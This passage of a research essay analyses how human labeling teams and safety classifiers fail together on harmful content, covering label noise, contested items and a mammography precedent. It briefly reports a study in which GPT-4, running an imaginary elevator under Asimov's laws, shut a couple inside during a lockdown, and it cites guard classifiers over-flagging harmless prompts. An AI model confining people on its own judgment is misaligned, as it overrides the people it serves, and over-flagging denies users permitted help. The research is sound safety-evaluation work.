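One promising pairing would have the first team say which rule in the harm policy an item breaks. The second team would not see the rules and would predict what is likely to happen if the system lets the item through. A drug advertisement disguised as one for party supplies may not obviously break any rule, but someone who has to imagine the delivery might question why the supplies are sold by the gram. The team with the rules might do better on banned insults whose consequences are hard to picture.

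Some evidence suggests that the two questions would produce different judgments. *Between Rules and Reality* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) varied the consequences, emotions and relationships in moral dilemmas and found that nearly all of the 22 language models tested became more willing to break a rule. People also responded to such changes, but most strongly to different ones than the models did. However, the study measured choices in dilemmas, not mistakes in labeling.

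The consequences team would be worth using only if it caught harmful items that the rules team misses. In the labeling example, a second team that uses the same method as the first misses 39% of the harmful items that the first team missed. The consequences team would have to miss clearly less than that, without raising more false alarms than a second rules team would. If it missed fewer items but raised more false alarms, that might only mean it was stricter.

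The other pair is single messages and whole conversations. People who read the whole conversation can notice a request that a user has broken into innocent-looking parts. People who see only one message can't fall for a cover story from earlier in the conversation, and they can't blame a chatbot's reply for something the user wrote, as some of the DICES raters did. A test would have to show that each group catches harmful items the other misses. If the conversation readers catch everything the single-message readers do, both teams should read whole conversations.

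### Calculating the covariance from existing labels

No published experiment seems to have measured the covariance of errors between labeling methods. Several have produced most of the data for it. Suppose that, for a harmful item x, kA of the nA annotators using method A say "harmless", and kB of the nB using method B do. Over N harmful items,

Cov(θA, θB) ≈ (1/N) Σ (kA/nA)(kB/nB) − mA mB

where mA and mB are the average miss rates. Different people use the two methods, so this product needs no correction for pairing a person with herself. The result should be well below the variance of θ within each method, which pairs of annotators using the same method can supply.

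| Public labels | Methods | Items | Labels per item and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Personal judgment, short definition, detailed rules | 200 | 20 |
| Kern and colleagues | Five screen layouts | 3,000 | 3 |
| Munir and colleagues | With and without a conversation first | 30 | 12 to 36 |
| Reiter and colleagues | 12 task designs, used by seven models | 3,000 | 3 per model |

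All of these experiments lack independent reference labels. The 200 tweets are the best place to start adding them, because the instructions differed most and an expert could label that many in an afternoon. The expert should not be one of the people who wrote the detailed rules, because that would make the group that followed those rules look better than it was. It would help if the expert could find out what the slang meant and whom a tweet was aimed at.

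Another possibility is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports that annotators answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence, and that 70 of the comments have more than 200 annotations each. A researcher could take answers about insults from half of the annotators and answers about violence from the other half, then calculate how much their mistakes overlap. However, every annotator saw all ten questions, which probably made the answers more alike than those of teams that each saw only one.

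## Whether classifiers fail where human labelers do

The labeling experiments compared people's labels, but in use, classifiers make most of the mistakes that let harmful items through. A classifier can fail on items that people find hard because it learned the wrong answer from mislabeled training items, or because the items are also hard for it to classify, for instance when the harm depends on a conversation missing from its input. Either cause can make classifiers trained on separate teams' labels fail on the same items, but better labels correct only the mistakes learned from wrong labels.

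### Random noise and consistent mistakes

Whether a classifier copies a mistake depends on how often similar training items have the wrong label. Suppose annotators mislabel a certain kind of harmful item at random with probability θ. A classifier that recognizes these items as similar will tend to predict their most common label. With enough examples, it learns the correct label if θ is below one half and the wrong one if θ is above one half. In the second case, more data makes it more confident in the wrong label.

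*Who Said What* (2017) demonstrated this on images of handwritten digits. When the researchers randomly changed half of the training labels to other digits, the trained network misread only 2.29% of the test images. With 80% of the labels wrong, it misread 8.23%. Even then, the correct digit was the most common label for images of each digit, at 20% compared with about 9% for each wrong digit. If there were only two labels, such as safe and unsafe, a network could learn nothing from data in which a random half of the labels were wrong.

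*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) concentrated the wrong labels on particular classes and found that networks tolerated them as long as the correct label stayed the most common by a small margin. Random errors make training less efficient, but *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) found that enough data can make up for this. Biased errors are more harmful. *Label noise in segmentation networks* (Vorontsov and Kadoury, 2021) added errors to the marked areas of brain tumors on scans and found that the trained models were fairly robust to unbiased errors but sensitive to biased ones. Chew and colleagues point out that research on label noise often assumes random flips, although real annotation errors follow patterns.

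Training can make matters worse on misleading items. In the invented labeling example, a randomly drawn team misses 60% of disguised drug advertisements on average. Either every team mislabels a random 60% of them, or 60% of teams mislabel all of them and the other teams none. The table shows what happens if two teams each train a classifier on plenty of examples and the classifiers have no difficulties of their own.

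| | One misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| The two teams' own labels | 5.1% | 1.99% |
| Classifiers, if each team errs at random within each kind of item | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Classifiers, if each team treats each kind of item consistently | 5.1% | 1.99% |

If the teams err at random, training has the same effect as a majority vote among a huge number of teams. Both classifiers miss every disguised advertisement and nothing else, so the second one adds nothing. If each team is consistent, its classifier copies that team's particular mistakes, and the benefit of hiring separate teams remains after training. A developer can tell which case is closer to the truth by checking whether each team gives similar items the same label.

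### Hateful or merely offensive

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested whether a different training method helps with items that divide annotators. They used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, each labeled by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained one version of BERT, a fairly small language model, on the majority label and another on soft labels, which are the shares of annotators who chose each label. A third version had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and the researchers averaged these outputs to get a prediction.

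| | Majority label | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy where they disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Accuracy on boundary posts | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong on boundary posts | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Boundary posts divided annotators between "hate speech" and "offensive", with nobody choosing "normal". They made up 405 (42.6%) of the 950 test posts with any disagreement. No method recovered the accuracy lost on them, and the small advantage of soft labels could easily be due to chance.

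Only calibration improved, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The version with one output per annotator was much less confident when it was wrong. This gain is limited because averaging many outputs tends to lower confidence on every post. The study reports confidence only for the errors, so we can't tell whether low confidence would help a reviewer find them.

Part of the accuracy gap comes from the reference labels. When three annotators split two to one, an annotator picked at random from the three matches the majority only 67% of the time. The classifiers match it 55 to 58% of the time, which is not very far below that.

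The annotators also highlighted the words that led them to their labels, which gives some idea of why they disagreed. Muhumuza and colleagues measured overlap as the number of words both annotators highlighted divided by the number either highlighted. On boundary posts, overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, and the difference was not significant. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. The researchers reasonably conclude that annotators often noticed the same things but drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places. Changing how the classifier is trained cannot fix this, because the annotators never agreed on where that line is.

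Confusing hate speech with offensive posts matters where the policy bans hate speech but allows offensive posts. It would do no harm in a safeguard that blocks both.

### Models that did not learn from the annotators

The same annotators supplied the HateXplain classifiers' training data and the majority labels used to test them, so the results don't show whether the classifiers copied the annotators' mistakes or had difficulties of their own. A language model that labels items from written instructions, without training on those labels, is more informative because it cannot have copied the mistakes in them.

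*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared 13 such models with three human coders on political texts from 14 studies. In the seven studies where the coders agreed most, the models' agreement with one coder averaged about 89% when the other two agreed and 66% when they split. Some of this drop is automatic, since a coder is harder to predict on a text that divides the others. Disagreement among the models, which is better evidence, rose from 0.075 on texts where the human coders were unanimous to 0.250 where they split, on a scale from 0 (complete agreement) to 0.5 (an even split).

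The instructions caused part of this shared difficulty. Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer, longer instructions for one study, which raised chance-corrected agreement among the coders from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed better with the coders, but two of the weaker ones did worse.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) tests both kinds of model on sexism in Arabic YouTube comments. Three native speakers of each comment's dialect labeled it. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two small models on the majority labels and gave GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' definition of sexism, with or without a few labeled examples. All these models were wrong on 30 to 45% of the comments that divided the annotators and on 9 to 23% of those where the annotators were unanimous. Again, one of the three annotators differs from the majority on every divided comment, so the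 models' error rates on those comments are close to the annotators' average of 33%.

Both trained models and GPT-5.6 Terra with both prompts got the same 48 of 1,347 test comments wrong. Both trained models got another 97 wrong that GPT-5.6 Terra got right with both prompts, and GPT-5.6 Terra got another 100 wrong with both prompts that both trained models got right. If the two kinds of model had erred independently, they would have shared about 20 errors instead of 48.

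Some of these shared errors may be the annotators' mistakes. Eleven of the 48 comments were derogatory generalizations about women that most annotators had not labeled sexist, although their guidelines covered stereotypes and insults. Another six made sense only with the video or the rest of the thread. Other studies have also found questionable reference labels. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), reviewers checked posts that were labeled hateful but that commercial moderation services had not flagged, and judged that 7 to 12% contained no hate. *GLiGuard* attributes a substantial share of its classifier's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels.

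Safeguards can fail together even when they were not trained on the same data. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that seven safeguards, most of which shared no training data, did not fail independently. Among pairs that did not include the guard classifier, differences in item difficulty accounted for 71% of the association between failures.

A shared definition can have the same effect. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), four language models all misclassified 26 sentences from HateCheck, a set of tests for hate-speech classifiers. Independent errors would have produced about 2.7 such sentences, even after accounting for differences in difficulty between kinds of test. In 24 of the 26, the models labeled general abuse as hate speech, while HateCheck reserves that label for attacks on protected groups. Most people would probably find these sentences easy to label once they knew this definition.

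### Where human and machine difficulty differ

Classifiers also struggle with harmless requests that contain alarming words, which give people little trouble. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the WildGuard classifier was right on only 77% of harmless prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito". *GLiGuard* describes false alarms on figurative uses of phrases such as "burn it down". The commercial services in *Lost in Moderation* flagged harmless sentences because they relied too heavily on words for groups of people, such as "gay" or "hindu". They also had trouble with implicit hate, which uses no obvious slur and made up 19 to 28% of each service's reviewed misses. People probably find implicit hate harder to recognize than open abuse too.

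Not all classifiers share these weaknesses. *Safety Reconstructed* also tested harmless prompts containing words that suggest an attempt to manipulate a model. WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and Granite became more likely to flag the prompts as the number of these words grew, but the paper's own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, raised no false alarms. LLaDA-Guard judges a prompt by how well it can reconstruct the text under each label, and this difference in method may have moved the errors to other items.

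Models can even err in opposite directions, in which case they rarely make the same mistake. *Safety-Flag* (2026) subtracted each model's miss rate from its false-alarm rate and got +0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged almost everything, and −0.44 for OLMo-2-7B, which missed a lot.

In the Arabic study, most of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false alarms, often on religious advice about women's modesty. With both prompts, it flagged 35 such comments that both trained models passed. All three annotators had labeled 23 of these as not sexist. The trained models had learned the annotators' view of this advice. If that view is wrong, they have copied a human mistake that GPT-5.6 Terra did not make. The trained models more often missed implicit sexism, such as comments that prescribe roles for women.

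A model's uncertainty also poorly predicted which comments divided people. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured how often a model was less certain about a randomly chosen divided comment than about a unanimous one. Chance would give 50%, and the rates were 58 to 67% for the trained models, 54 to 62% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 59 to 60% for a simple method based on word frequencies. Choosing prompts by classifier uncertainty, as the researchers did for AIMS, will therefore miss many items that people find hard.

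### Readers and a computer aid in breast cancer screening

The nearest precedent for comparing human and machine difficulty item by item is the breast cancer work of Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi. They reanalyzed a British trial in which 50 specialists judged X-ray images of 60 cancers and 120 normal cases. Each specialist saw every case once with and once without a computer aid that marks suspicious areas.

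In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) found a large overlap between the cancers that human readers missed and those that the detection aid missed. Readers working without the aid missed 14% of the cancers it marked correctly and 57% of those it did not. The reader and the aid both failed in 14.3% of all pairings of a reader with a cancer, compared with about 6.2% if their failures were independent.

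Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, estimated each cancer's difficulty as the share of unaided readers who missed it. All 50 readers caught 18 of the 60 cancers, while at least half of them missed the 15 most difficult. The aid marked 82% of the other 45 but only 27% of those 15. (These percentages imply 41 marked cancers, but the paper elsewhere gives 45, so the true figures may be slightly higher.)

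This overlap probably has little to do with copied labels. A follow-up study, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), used cases on which the developers had trained the aid, and biopsies or later screening had established every diagnosis. Some tumors are hard for both people and programs to find in an X-ray.

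If readers had caught every cancer the aid marked correctly and otherwise decided as before, their miss rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 14.3%, but it fell only to 24.2%. Povyakalo and colleagues found that small gains and losses had nearly canceled out. With the aid, the 44 less discriminating readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, but the six most discriminating readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. The size of that loss is quite uncertain because the researchers chose these groups after seeing the results and six readers is a very small sample.

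The 2004 follow-up gives stronger evidence that the aid could mislead readers. It used 30 cancers, 20 of which the aid had failed to mark correctly, and 30 normal cases. Twenty readers judged them with the aid and 19 others without it. On cancers where the aid had placed no mark at all, readers made the correct decision 21% of the time with the aid and 46% without it. After the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the X-rays, the figures were 33% and 54%. The researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random, but the groups were similar in experience.

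Readers apparently took the absence of marks as a sign that a case was normal, although the aid was meant only to draw their attention to suspicious areas. This was fairly reasonable, since the aid marked most cancers and many harmless features. But as a result, the reader and the aid no longer failed independently on a given case.

Strigini and colleagues had allowed for this in their model. Let m(x) be the probability that the aid fails on cancer x, r(x) the probability that the reader misses x when the aid succeeds, and t(x) the increase in that probability when the aid fails. Then

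P(reader misses x) = r(x) + m(x) × t(x)

In their invented example, 90% of cancers are easy and 10% are difficult. The aid fails on 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. When it fails, the reader's miss rate rises from 14% to 18% on easy cancers and from 40% to 90% on difficult ones. Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. If the aid failed a tenth as often on easy cancers, the reader would still miss 18.7% overall. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower the overall rate to 17.1%, even though they are much rarer.

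The same reasoning applies when annotators work alongside a classifier. A developer should first improve the classifier on harmful items that annotators often miss and on which its verdict changes their decisions. To identify these items, the developer needs some annotators to label them without seeing the verdict.

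## Contested cases without a correct label

Knight and Leveson could compare every output with a gold program, and biopsies or later screening established the diagnoses in the breast cancer research. Many harm labels cannot be checked against a comparable standard. Zhang and Çöltekin give the example of a post joking that Donald Trump would love April Fools' Day, the one day when fake news is acceptable. Three raters called it offensive, three called it inoffensive, and nobody chose "maybe".

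*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why an item can have more than one correct answer. The task may be ambiguous, because it lacks information that raters need, or vague, because it does not specify where to draw the line. More information may settle an ambiguous case, but a vague criterion requires somebody to decide where the line is. Until then, it is unclear what would count as a failure by a labeling team.

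### Four possible references

A developer who wants to count failures on contested items must first choose what the labels should match. The obvious choice is a ruling by whoever owns the policy, which gives a definite answer but no way to detect mistakes in the ruling itself. For *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, three experts labeled replies separately, discussed unresolved disagreements in light of the policy, and recorded a final label with a confidence level. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) used a simpler rule, taking one designated annotator's labels as final. The two annotators disagreed on 29 of 200 replies, so designating the other would have reversed about 15% of the labels.

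Another possible reference is the view of a stated population, such as adults in one country. Items that closely divide the population need many raters. If 55% of the population would call an item harmful, a random sample of 100 people has about a 13% chance of producing a majority for "harmless". The sample needs nearly 400 people before a 55% result is clearly different from an even split.

Later observed harm is an appealing standard because it can show that both the policy's owner and the public were wrong. But if one in 1,000 replies of a certain kind leads to a serious injury, judging each reply by its outcome would make the label "harmful" wrong for the other 999, even though blocking them all might be sensible. Outcomes are therefore better evidence about kinds of items than about single items. They are also missing for everything the system blocked.

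Finally, the reference can be the full distribution of judgments, such as 55% "harmful" and 45% "harmless". No single label can match that distribution, so a team does not fail by choosing either label for one item. It can still fail over many items, for instance by calling every one of 100 such items harmful.

### The same two labels under each reference

Suppose a chatbot explains to a parent how to read a 16-year-old's messages without the teenager noticing. In an invented group of informed people, half parents and half youth workers, 55% call the reply harmful, including 40% of the parents and 70% of the youth workers. Two labeling teams, one representing parents and the other youth workers, both label the reply "harmless". The policy's owner rules that it is harmful, but the reply causes no harm.

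| Reference | Answer it gives | Result for the two teams |
|---|---|---|
| Policy owner's ruling | Harmful | Coincident failure |
| Majority of the whole group | Harmful | Coincident failure |
| Majority of the people each team represents | Harmless for parents, harmful for youth workers | Single failure |
| Later observed harm | Harmless | No failure |
| Full distribution | 55% harmful, 45% harmless | No failure |

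When both teams are judged against the same yes-or-no reference answer, coincident failures can occur only on items where the teams agree, so the choice of reference matters most for those items.

A developer who cannot settle on a reference can report a range instead. Guerdan and colleagues propose such a range for language model performance. In their simulation, assuming a single correct answer made performance look worse than it was. Suppose two teams label 1,000 items, of which 100 are contested. Both teams are wrong on 20 of the settled items, and they agree on 60 of the contested ones. The rate of coincident failure is then between 2% and 8%, depending on how many of those 60 shared labels count as wrong.

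### The case for fixing one answer

A filter has to block the parent's reply or let it through, so every contested item gets an answer. If the policy doesn't determine that answer, it may depend on chance. *CoPE* cites research in which moderation classifiers of similar accuracy gave the same content different labels because of seemingly minor choices during their development. Users would find it hard to accept a decision that could have been different after another training run.

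He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, compare rules for AI systems with laws. They asked GPT-4 to operate an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. During a lockdown against a deadly virus, GPT-4 shut a couple in the elevator to keep them safe. Later, under the same rules, it let them out, reasoning that confining them longer might do more harm than good.

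The researchers then took 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured how much a panel of models disagreed about whether a rule had been followed. They used entropy, which needs no reference labels and is zero when all the models agree and highest when they split evenly. Rewriting ambiguous rules and telling the models how to interpret them each significantly reduced the disagreement. However, entropy, like any measure of agreement, cannot show whether the new wording is good.

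He and colleagues don't think all vagueness is a mistake. A broad standard can adapt to cases nobody foresaw, and people with different aims may be able to agree on it. Courts limit the resulting inconsistency through appeals and precedents. A labeling project that wants to keep a broad rule would need something similar, such as a searchable record of past rulings.

### Disagreements between reasonable readings

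Other researchers object that forcing one answer discards information. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) studied why annotators disagreed about Reddit comments. Three annotators described each comment's main toxic implication by answering set questions, such as whom it was about and whether it accused them of bad behavior. The researchers analyzed 47 English comments that all three agreed had a toxic implication.

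The annotators at first gave identical answers for 34 to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their own errors and marked answers that differed but were equally right, at least 72% of the comments involved no real disagreement for every question. Most of the remaining differences were subjective, meaning that the annotators preferred different readings but accepted the others as valid. One comment asked whether an earthquake was God's punishment for Turkey's turn away from secularism. Different annotators recorded harm to Muslim Turks, bad behavior by President Erdoğan or bad behavior by his government, and they accepted all three answers as correct.

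The results for whole descriptions are less reassuring. Only 4% were identical at first, and 43% matched or were compatible after corrections. About a fifth contained a difference that the annotators could not reconcile. The annotators also classified their own disagreements while looking at everyone's answers, which may have made them more willing to treat differences as reconcilable. The analysis also excludes disputes over whether a comment was toxic at all, where agreement in English was only fair (κ = 0.35). It is therefore better evidence that people can agree on "harmful" for different reasons than that disputes about the label itself would disappear on closer inspection.

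Some of the differences arose because each annotator had to pick one main implication. A yes-or-no label has the same problem if a rater thinks both answers are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). They propose asking each rater for a "response set" of every answer they consider reasonable.

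Two very different groups could produce the 55/45 split over the parent's reply:

| | Only "harmful" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Only "harmless" is reasonable | "Harmful" when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided group | 55% | 0% | 45% | 55% |
| Undecided group | 20% | 70% | 10% | 55% |

In the undecided group, people who find both answers reasonable choose between them by coin toss. Fully 90% of this group would accept "harmful" and 80% would accept "harmless", so few of its members would call either label a mistake. In the divided group, about half would object whatever the team decided. Zhang and Çöltekin offer a measure that separates the two cases, the Opposition Index:

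2 × (the smaller of the shares at the two ends) × (1 − the share in the middle)

Counting "both" as the middle, the index is 0.90 for the divided group and 0.06 for the undecided one.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot reveal response sets, meaning all the answers a rater considers reasonable, unless the task has a separate option for every combination of answers, such as a "maybe" that raters must choose when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. This matters when comparing people with models, because the two may choose differently when they find more than one answer reasonable. When models judged the fluency of summaries, a model that answered "no" under forced choice also considered "yes" reasonable 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

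Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by its agreement with forced choices could give results up to 31% worse than choosing it by response sets. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers arrived at that figure by simulating human response sets, assuming the range of behavior they had measured in models. Nobody yet knows how often human annotators of harm would accept both labels, although asking them would be easy.

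### Correlated decisions without a reference

The Eckhardt–Lee model can describe contested items if it tracks decisions instead of failures. Let p(x) be the probability that a randomly drawn team labels item x "harmful". Because each team votes internally, p(x) is further from one half than the share of individuals who would say "harmful", but to keep the arithmetic simple, suppose p(x) is 0.55 for the parent's reply.

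Two separately drawn teams both say "harmful" with probability p² and both say "harmless" with probability (1 − p)², so

P(agree on x) = p(x)² + (1 − p(x))²

With p at 0.55, this is 0.3025 + 0.2025, or 50.5%, hardly more than for two coin tosses. Averaging over all items, with p̄ as the mean of p(x), gives

P(agree) = p̄² + (1 − p̄)² + 2Var(p)

The first two terms are the agreement that independent decisions would produce. The last term is the extra agreement because some items look more harmful than others. Var(p) is also the covariance between the two teams' decisions, just as Var(θ) was the covariance between their failures.

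But correlated decisions are often desirable. Two teams that never make a mistake always agree, so their decisions are perfectly correlated. A developer who tried to lower this correlation could end up with worse labels. The formula measures how likely a second team is to repeat the first team's decision, and leaves out whether the decision was right:

| Item | p(x) | Teams agree | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
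| Advertisement for party supplies | 0.05 | 90.5% | 0.25% |
| Drug advertisement disguised as one for party supplies | 0.05 | 90.5% | 90.25% |
| Reply to the parent | 0.55 | 50.5% | Depends on the reference |

As with the statistical models of annotators, the first two items cannot be distinguished by their votes. Agreement is also the same at p = 0.45 and p = 0.55, so it does not show which way the teams lean.

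p(x) still predicts how a safeguard will treat contested items. A single team blocks the parent's reply 55% of the time, a majority of three 57%, a one-out-of-two system about 80% (1 − 0.45²), and a cascade 30%. A developer who adds a second team to catch more drug advertisements therefore also makes the policy on contested items much stricter, perhaps without meaning to.

A clear ruling from the policy's owner would move p(x) close to 0 or 1, and the teams would nearly always agree. This would make enforcement more consistent, but the new labels would contain much less information than the old ones about what people think of the reply. A developer can enforce the ruling and still keep that information by saving the votes cast before it.

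### Practical responses and their costs

The easiest response is to leave contested items out of the data. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a safety dataset of images and text, discards images on which two models give conflicting judgments. The classifier will still receive such items in use, but it will not have been trained on them. If the developer also removes them from the test set, the measured error rate falls even though the classifier has not improved.

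Escalating contested items to the policy's owner produces consistent answers but is slow. Suppose a service handles a million items a day, 1% are contested, and each ruling takes two minutes. Ruling on all of them would take about 42 people working eight hours a day. Applying one ruling to many similar items reduces the work but increases the damage a bad ruling does.

Developers can also keep the disagreement in the label. *SafeAtlas-VL* rates requests and replies on five levels of safety. The levels for clearly safe and clearly unsafe content require three safety classifiers to agree, and the three levels in between record disagreement. Users of such labels need to know whose disagreement they record. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes finding "controversial" items by training stricter and looser models on differently balanced data and looking for conflicting predictions. These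 items are close to the models' dividing line between safe and unsafe, but informed people may not disagree about them.

Collecting human distributions means paying many raters for each item, and response sets may take them more effort than forced choices. Predicting the distributions from the text is cheaper, but Zhang and Çöltekin found that their models often underestimated opposition on the most divided items. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues did almost as well with only about 100 pairs of forced-choice and response-set ratings as with complete response sets. They argue that whoever uses the labels should decide how to resolve doubtful cases. Choosing a threshold is another policy decision that somebody has to defend. For example, a filter for children might block anything that 30% of raters call harmful, while a tool for researchers might block only what 70% call harmful.

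Whatever developers choose, they can state whose view a label represents. This requires little beyond keeping records, and it shows when a group was outvoted. In the DICES conversations, Oesterling and colleagues found that college-educated raters labeled a reply suggesting tea for a cough as unsafe, while raters with a high school education or less labeled it safe. The researchers suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to a model of the majority's labels, so that it flags whatever any of these groups considers harmful. That protects minorities from being outvoted on harm, but the objections add up, as in a one-out-of-n system. If four groups each object to a different 2% of the items that the majority considers harmless, the system blocks 8% of them.
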